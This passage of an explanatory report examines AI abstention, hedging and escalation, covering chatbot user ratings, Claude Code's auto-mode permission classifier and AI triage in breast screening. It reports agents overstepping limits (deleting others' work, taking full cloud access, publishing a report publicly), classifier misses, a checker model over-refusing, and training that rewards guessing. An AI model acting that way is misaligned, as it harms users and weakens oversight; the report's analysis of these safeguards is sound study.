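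AVA's users suggested other ways for it to decline. One found "I don't know" rude and preferred something like "do you mean?" Another wanted AVA to ask for a year, place or government agency so that it could search again. A third proposed "I am still learning about this", which is friendlier but would mislead users if the system wasn't learning. Asking for the missing detail seems by far the most useful, as it was for the parent's ibuprofen question.

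A system can also answer while expressing doubt. The main experiments on this approach are from 2024. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some of them, the researchers added a hedge to the start of half the AI's answers, chosen at random regardless of whether they were right.

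People who saw hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." had less confidence in the AI, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw none. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The personal hedges reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but didn't eliminate it.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the share of people who relied on an answer ranged from 84 percent when it began "I am sure it's" to 4 percent when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A strong enough hedge can therefore have almost the same effect as declining to answer. Microsoft's design guidance has since adopted the first-person wording that Kim and colleagues tested, with a warning that such measures can backfire and need testing on a product's actual users. People have had two more years to get used to chatbots'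 disclaimers, so hedging may well reduce reliance less now.

### The trade-off on 100 questions

Suppose a chatbot drafts answers to 100 questions and 20 of them are wrong. Its checking step flags 25 drafts, of which 15 are wrong, and the chatbot declines to answer all 25 of those questions.

| | Answers everything | Abstains on 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers delivered | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 20 | 5 |
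| Questions without an answer | 0 | 25 |
| Error rate among delivered answers | 20% | 6.7% |

The system has removed three quarters of the errors but has also withheld 10 right answers. Using the earlier harm values for medicine doses, 100 units for a wrong answer and 10 for no answer, total harm falls from 2,000 units to 750. Withholding these 25 drafts reduces total harm whenever a wrong answer is at least 1.7 times as harmful as no answer (25 / 15).

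Users would probably feel that the chatbot had got worse. If they rated each reply as Nahar's participants did, average satisfaction would fall from 3.62 to 3.08, or to 3.15 if the chatbot gave a reason each time it declined to answer. Even a perfect checking step, which withheld all 20 wrong answers and no right ones, would lower the average to 3.24, because people prefer a false answer to no answer.

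They would also see little of the benefit. If users notice one error in five, as in the earlier example, the chatbot seems 96 percent accurate before the change and nearly 99 percent accurate after it. An improvement of under three points is much easier to overlook than 25 missing answers.

These sums hold only if ratings from an experiment where half the answers were false also apply to a more accurate chatbot. The studies suggest that users can be dissatisfied with single replies without thinking less of the whole system. Users who consider themselves experts might even follow the remaining 75 answers more readily, while less confident users might follow them a little less.

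The bigger danger is that users leave, as the AVA user threatened to. If they take the 25 unanswered questions to another chatbot that makes the same mistakes and never abstains, they still get the 15 wrong answers. A real system may also withhold far more than 10 right answers per 100 questions. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers when it answered, but declined 57 percent of the questions it should have answered.

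### When user ratings become training data

Developers commonly train chatbots on human feedback. People rate or compare replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people prefer false answers to replies that decline to answer, the chatbot can learn to guess.

The ratings from Nahar's study show how strong the incentive could be. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns an average rating of

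*3.78p + 2.97(1 − p)*

while an unexplained abstention earns about 1.24. The guess wins even when *p* is zero. Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, a problem that *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also describes, at least make a hopeless guess no better than silence. These ratings make it much better.

This is an inference, because nobody trained a model on these ratings. Developers can ask their raters to check facts, and a rater who knows an answer is false may prefer an abstention. Asking users about trust instead of satisfaction may not help much, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with different versions of an AI system. They rated their trust in the ordinary version at 4.26 out of 5, and in a version designed to be objective at 3.73.

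Current models behave as if they had learned to guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models that were told the penalty for a wrong answer and allowed to abstain. They almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. The paper attributes this partly to training on human preferences, where abstaining can count as unhelpful.

Where a computer can check the answers, developers can reward abstention without asking users, but choosing the reward is difficult. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school math problems, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70 percent of the time, so by the earlier formula for penalties, answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34 points. After training with a quarter of that penalty, it abstained on 1 to 3 percent of new problems.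 With four times the penalty, it learned to stop answering instead of learning to tell hard problems from easy ones. It abstained on at least 99 percent of new problems, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

Other reward schemes worked better. *Abstain-R1* (2026) penalized the model for abstaining on answerable questions, and the model recovered much of the accuracy it had lost through excessive caution. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could cut wrong answers significantly without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. Both methods depend on knowing which answers are right, but when a parent asks about a sick child, user ratings may be the only feedback the company gets.

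### Handing the user to a person

Unlike abstention, escalation can still give users an answer. If reviewers in the 100-question example settle 95 percent of the 25 flagged cases correctly, users get about 94 right answers and 6 wrong ones. However, users have to wait for the 25 flagged answers, and someone has to pay the reviewers.

There is very little research on how users feel when an AI declines to answer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest evidence, a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. In August 2024, an AI agent handled routine customer service chats for 302 workers, who supervised it and took over when necessary. The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that other workers handled from start to finish.

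| How the AI's chat ended | Share of AI chats | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Length of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated it because the request was beyond the AI | 44% | No significant difference | 19% longer |
| Software escalated it because the customer was frustrated | 9% | 0.93 lower | 41% longer |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | 0.52 lower | 10% longer |
| The AI finished alone | 35% | 0.86 lower | 65% shorter |

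Customers who reached a person because the AI couldn't handle their request were about as satisfied as those who dealt with a person throughout. Frustrated customers were much less satisfied, and more of them came back within a week with the same problem. Software tended to escalate their chats late, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other escalated chats. Wang and colleagues suspect these workers saw little chance of putting things right.

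Alibaba randomly assigned workers to use the AI, but it didn't randomly assign which customers' chats were escalated. The researchers matched the chats on 12 characteristics, but customers who became frustrated may already have had harder problems. Only 17 percent of chats in the experiment received a rating, and a customer service rating doesn't measure trust in the AI. Most importantly, no customers got an abstention instead of a person, so the experiment can't show which they would have preferred.

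If the timing pattern seen on Taobao holds elsewhere, a chatbot that advises parents on medicine doses should offer to connect them with a pharmacist the first time it can't answer, rather than after it has said "I don't know" three times.

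## Blocking an AI agent's actions automatically instead of asking the user

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands on its user's computer. A single mistaken command can delete a folder or publish a password before anyone reads the finished work. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve nearly every file edit and command. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic blocking the default for most subscribers and published figures on how well each approach stops dangerous actions.

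### Asking before every command

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original rule, under which the agent asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic had reason to be careful, since its March 2026 article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which the agent deleted other lines of work from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and tried to restructure a live database.

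Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of plans for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

The two figures don't prove it, because if 97 percent of the commands were harmless, a user who read every one would also approve 97 percent. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

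Developers also admit to approving agents' actions without reading the requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked the agent's code, 61 percent did so. The figure was 70 percent among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, compared with 43 percent among those who didn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems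 they hear of and how many actions they approve.

Reading an approval prompt doesn't always help, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains.

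### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces the user with a classifier, in this case a second LLM that reviews the agent's actions before they run. An action goes through up to five steps:

1. Fixed rules settle the easy cases. File searches and most file reads go ahead, and so do most edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually undo. Users can add rules of their own, but auto mode suspends any that would let arbitrary code run.
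2. A fast filter checks everything else. The classifier answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. Actions it allows go ahead.
3. A slower check reviews what the filter flagged. The same classifier gets the same information but reasons step by step before it decides.
4. If the slower check also objects, the software blocks the action and tells the agent why. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the job.
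5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Approving the action in question restarts auto mode.

In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier caught the mismatch. In another, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

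The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier commands. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made it worse at handling actions that went beyond the user's request. But without the results, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

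False positives do little harm when the agent can retry, because it usually finds another route and the user may never have to intervene. Users can also lift many blocks if they say specifically what they are allowing. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, a user who wants to permit a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, has to name the branch it will overwrite, not just say "you can force-push".

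In March, if a session reached the limit on blocked actions and nobody was there to answer a prompt, the software ended the session. Now it keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue.

### Errors at each stage

In March 2026 Anthropic reported how often each stage was wrong. It measured false positives on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

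| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check released about 95 percent of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged, along with about 11 percent of the overeager ones. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, the share of blocked actions that were overeager would rise from about 1 percent with the filter alone to about 17 percent with both stages. With the filter alone, the agent would face 20 times as many needless blocks and be close to unusable, and its users would probably go back to switching off all checks.

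The 17 percent figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated that as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

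### Limits that the user never stated

Two outside tests found far more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the intended limits. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70 percent of those that exceeded the limits and blocked 32 percent of those that didn't. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to differences in the tasks and don't see a contradiction.

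In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on a newer version and investigated why the misses happen. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files and the permission checker approves, although the benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 such actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones.

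Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions, both with and without an added sentence stating the limits. The checker missed 16 of the 24 without the sentence and 2 with it. The sentence also reduced wrongful blocks from 42 to 2 percent. When the agent had the sentence from the start, it never proposed an action outside the limits.

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in the slower check, and the software treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

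The miss rates in these two tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier applies a rule it has. They do show a weakness in replacing the user, who knows whose files the agent may delete. As with the ibuprofen bottle, the best response is to ask a question. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode instead encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

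### People and the classifier on the same commands

For its August article, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

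The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either auto mode or a tester could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person to auto mode raises the catch rate by just over half a percentage point, but that person has to answer all those prompts. The gain is small because the testers rejected only 5 percent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15 percent of those it caught.

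If auto mode had escalated its 937 flagged commands to these testers instead of blocking them, and they had decided as they did in the study, they would have approved 800 and the catch rate would have dropped from 89 to 13 percent. These testers missed 86 percent of bad outputs. In the earlier cost model for medicine doses, escalation stopped being worthwhile once reviewers missed 80 percent.

Approval fatigue explains part of this. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. But shorter sessions would not have fixed the problem, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

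In one study, showing people only flagged actions didn't make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven. In a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the seven. However, 18 prompts may have been too few to tire the first group.

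Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, and people didn't need technical knowledge to judge actions like buying a $25 lounge pass. The actions were also milder, and some people may have approved them because they liked the idea. The two catch rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that 13.6 percent is not a fixed limit on how much people can catch.

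Yan also had people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. This group blocked the least, about 40 percent.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic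 tested.

This comparison involves real projects and damage, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how risky their work was. Manual mode also lets users set rules that pre-approve commands, so some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt. The grading model could also have made mistakes, but these would create a gap only if they were more common in one mode.

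Using only flagged sessions is a bigger problem. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 in auto mode, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the modes were equally safe. The bias could just as easily understate auto mode's advantage. Without knowing what share of all sessions in each mode were harmful, readers can't tell which mode does less damage.

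### When to keep approving by hand

The experiment is the stronger evidence, but Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and used the results to justify a change it wanted to make. The August article also doesn't report the study's false positive rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The 0.4 percent rate from March came from a test of an earlier version on Anthropic employees.

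The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. A developer who could lose a week's work would presumably look harder, and might recognize a dangerous command that a stranger to the project would miss. But even developers who caught five times as many as the testers would catch only 68 percent, well short of 89 percent. The surveys also suggest that many developers approve actions carelessly in their own projects.

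Auto mode may not be the right choice for careful users, even if it compares well with typical ones. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would have let through 11 percent of the harmful actions. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves when these affect production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

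Users can follow that advice without going back to approving every action. They can set a rule that requires a prompt for chosen commands, such as those that push code to a shared repository, and let auto mode handle the rest. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. If those prompts are rare, users may be less likely to approve them out of habit.

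## Breast cancer screening: AI that decides which scans get more human attention

Usually, only the user reviews a coding agent's work, but in European breast cancer screening, the standard is for two radiologists to check every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). Some programs now use AI to decide which scans need two radiologists, and a large trial has followed women for two years to count the cancers that screening missed.

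### Two readers for every scan

In ordinary double reading, two radiologists each judge a scan normal or suspicious. In Germany they work independently, while in southern Sweden the second can see the first one's verdict. Difficult or disputed scans go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for tests such as an ultrasound or a biopsy.

A second radiologist's reading adds little on most scans. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

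Two large studies used AI to direct radiologists' attention in different ways. In the Swedish MASAI trial, scans with a high risk score went to two readers and the rest to one. In the German PRAIM study, the software labeled clearly normal scans as normal and warned radiologists when they had judged a suspicious scan to be normal.

### How MASAI assigned readers

The MASAI trial screened women at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022. A commercial system, Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale that puts roughly a tenth of scans at each level. Scans that scored 10 got two readers and the rest got one, so a second reading depended on how a scan ranked against others rather than on an estimated chance of cancer.

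Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn the marks on only after reading the scan without them. The software labeled about the top 1 percent as extra-high risk, and radiologists were supposed to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Lång and colleagues checked the trial's safety after the first 80,000 women. The AI group made up half of them:

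| AI score | Scans | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |
| Extra-high risk (part of 10) | 490 | 2 | 136 | about 4 |

The 7 percent of scans that scored 10 contained 85 percent of the cancers that radiologists found. About one scan in 160 led to a cancer diagnosis in the whole group, compared with one in 14 on the high-risk list. This higher rate should help radiologists if people overlook rare targets more often than common ones. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores for this reason, hoping to reduce missed cancers on high-risk scans and false alarms on low-risk ones.

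The table includes only the cancers that radiologists found, though, and they may have looked less hard at scans with low scores.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. About 30 percent of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow too fast to have been present at the screening, some don't show up on a mammogram, and some were visible but the radiologist missed them. Lång and colleagues report that 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram when someone re-examines it. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

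Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better measure of harm than the number of cancers that screening finds. Screening finds some tumors that would never have made the woman ill (overdiagnosis), and treating them causes harm. The number found also leaves out every cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Interval cancers include these, because a woman with a growing lump goes to a doctor whether or not anyone flagged her scan. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, but random assignment should divide the unavoidable ones about evenly between the groups.

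*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's main result. The table combines this result with the workload and detection figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

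| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared. With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers, without raising more false alarms.

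The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers rather than missing fewer. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4 percent. Finding more harmless tumors would also raise sensitivity.

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others may never have caused illness. Hernström and colleagues' results are partly reassuring, because 53 of the extra cancers were invasive, most of the additional invasive ones were small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, and both groups had the same number of low-grade tumors confined to the milk ducts. But according to ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and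 Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half*, finding more tumors confined to the milk ducts at screening didn't reduce the number diagnosed afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI's main test was for non-inferiority, which means checking whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. The margin was 20 percent more interval cancers.

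The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. The result makes it unlikely that AI-supported reading increases interval cancers by more than about 18 percent. It doesn't establish a reduction, because a ratio of 1, meaning no difference, is well inside the interval. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline is true of the interval cancers in this trial, but the gap of 11 could easily be due to chance.

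The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same uncertainty in absolute terms, from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. In a program that screens a million women, that range is equivalent to between 700 fewer interval cancers and 280 more.

The 20 percent margin is a value judgment. Lång and colleagues explain that they set it by weighing interval cancers against reading work. At the double-reading group's rate, a 20 percent increase would mean about 19 more interval cancers among 53,000 women, while using AI avoided about 48,000 readings. Someone who would accept at most a 10 percent increase would have to call the same result inconclusive.

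### Where MASAI's extra cancers came from

In MASAI, software picked out the risky scans for two people to read, and screening found 76 additional cancers. Extra readers can't explain the increase, because no scan in the AI group got more readers than it would have in ordinary double reading. MASAI is therefore a weaker case for escalation than it first appears.

The more likely causes are the marks on suspicious areas, the visible scores and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women. Radiologists may also have studied high-scoring scans for longer, but the trial didn't measure reading time. The trial tested all of these together. A third group, with AI marks and two readers for every scan, would have helped to separate their effects.

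Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every scan with AI support. The radiologists found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women on ordinary mammograms, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years. This suggests that the AI's information can raise detection even when it isn't used to sort scans, though a comparison with earlier patients is weaker evidence than a randomized one.

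The saved work came from the sorting, which let radiologists skip the second reading on about 93 percent of scans. The trial detected no rise in missed cancers. This suggests that a second reader adds little on those scans, at least when the remaining reader has the AI's help, but it doesn't show that adding people to flagged cases prevents harm.

### Decision referral

The German design comes from a 2022 study by Leibig and colleagues, which used about 1.2 million past mammogram examinations from eight screening sites. The study proposed "decision referral", in which the AI classifies scans that score below a lower threshold as normal and those that score above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides the scans in between, as with CoDoC's middle range of scores.

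At two sites whose scans were not used in training, the AI alone found 84.6 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3 percent of the healthy women. The average radiologist did better, with 87.2 and 93.4 percent. But the AI was better than the radiologist on the scans it was sure about, so decision referral beat the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points on cancers and 1.0 on healthy women, while letting the AI clear 63 percent of scans.

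This was a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every confident classification, which removed the need to guess how they would respond to the AI's output. Double reading had found all the cancers in the data, so the study couldn't test whether the AI would catch cancers that both readers missed.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, then tested the idea at 12 German screening sites in the PRAIM study. Vara, the company that makes the system, had funded the 2022 work, and some of PRAIM's authors work there. In PRAIM, the AI tagged clearly normal scans in the radiologist's worklist but made no decisions by itself. If it classified a scan as highly suspicious, it showed a warning only after the radiologist had judged the scan normal. The warning marked the suspicious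 area, and the radiologist could change the verdict or reject the warning.

| Stage | Scans | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Read with AI support | 260,739 | n/a |
| Warning triggered | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Warning shown | 2,233 | 56% |
| Warning accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

In the 1,726 cases where the software triggered a warning but didn't show it, the radiologist had already found the scan suspicious. At least 9 percent of the warnings that radiologists saw were for women with cancer. The true share could be higher, since some of the women whose warnings radiologists rejected may also have had cancer.

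Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be too strong, because another reader also checked each scan and could have flagged it independently. Still, the warnings are closer to a test of escalation than MASAI's sorting is, because they made readers look again at scans they had just judged normal. Many of those second looks led to a cancer diagnosis.

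### Cancers in scans tagged as normal

The AI tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal. Radiologists read them anyway, sent 8,032 to a consensus meeting and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer.

Finding cancer in those 20 women is the argument for having people read scans that the AI is sure about. But radiologists also recalled 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer. Scans with the normal tag took an average of 39 seconds to read, so reading all of them once takes nearly 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, the AI group would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than the comparison group, with 15 percent fewer recalls.

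But the AI may have missed more than 20 cancers. Any that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear only later, as interval cancers, and the study hadn't yet followed the women long enough to count those.

### Radiologists who saw the label

In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software or their usual program, so scans weren't assigned at random. Some used the AI software to read scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. As a result, 59 percent of the scans in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53 percent in the other group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit from radiologists during the study and had to change their analysis.

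Before correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After weighting for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read each scan, the rates were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, a difference of 17.6 percent. The correction makes sense in direction, because the habit had filled the AI group with easy, healthy scans. Several alternative methods gave similar results, but about half of the estimated advantage depends on the correction.

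Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans without a label. Some of that difference is harmless because normal scans are easier to read, but automation bias could account for some of it.

The study's counts contain a possible sign of this. Among scans that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group (20 in 154,891) and 0.23 per 1,000 in the comparison group (25 in 107,164). They sent about 5 percent of these scans to a consensus meeting in both groups, so those using the AI didn't automatically accept its classification. The gap could be due to chance because there were so few cancers, and radiologists moving doubtful scans to their usual program may also have contributed.

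In MASAI, Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false positive rate as a sign that the AI's scores and marks hadn't biased readers in a harmful way. But that rate only rules out an increase in false alarms, and a radiologist who trusts a low score too much will miss cancers. The interval cancer results are better evidence of missed cancers, and they are reassuring within the limits of the non-inferiority margin.

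### What happened to the rejected warnings

PRAIM's radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, more than half of those they saw. The simulation behind the design had assumed they would reject none. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 39 percent of the 655 women with extra-high-risk scans, despite instructions to recall nearly all of them.

Many of these rejections must have been right. Recalling the other 400 or so women in MASAI would have increased recalls in the AI group by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues see the rejections as showing how important it is for radiologists to make the final decision. But these counts don't show how many of the women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the rejected warnings may have been missed opportunities, and left the question to a follow-up after two to three years.

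Other studies show that radiologists do reject correct warnings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined 93 cancers that the AI had flagged and a pair of human readers had overruled. Of these, 28 became interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening. But the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women for whom experts had recorded the cancer's position, so a radiologist who looked there had good reason to dismiss the warning. In the other 48, it had correctly marked at least one cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI had correctly flagged the cancer in 13 of the 45 cases where second readers missed it.

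If a second look at the same image doesn't settle the matter, a different test might. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial of women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI risk scores were high. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't.

### Why review works in screening

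Radiologists in these programs are experienced reviewers. In MASAI, 14 of the 16 had read screening scans for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 a year. They also find out whether they were right, because biopsies settle most of the serious suspicions and cancer registries eventually record many of the cancers they missed.

A second look is also routine. A suspicious scan can go to a consensus meeting, and a recall leads to more tests before any treatment, so a false positive usually means some anxious days and another appointment for the woman. Both designs also had radiologists judge the scan before they saw the AI's marks, which made the marks less likely to influence them.

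Few other systems have all of this. A developer who approves a coding agent's commands typically has no second reader and may learn of a mistake only when something breaks. No registry connects a child's wrong medicine dose to the chatbot that recommended it. Utah's prescription pilots have trained reviewers, but in Legion's pilot the AI is evaluated by how often physicians agree with it, which would miss any mistake they agreed with.

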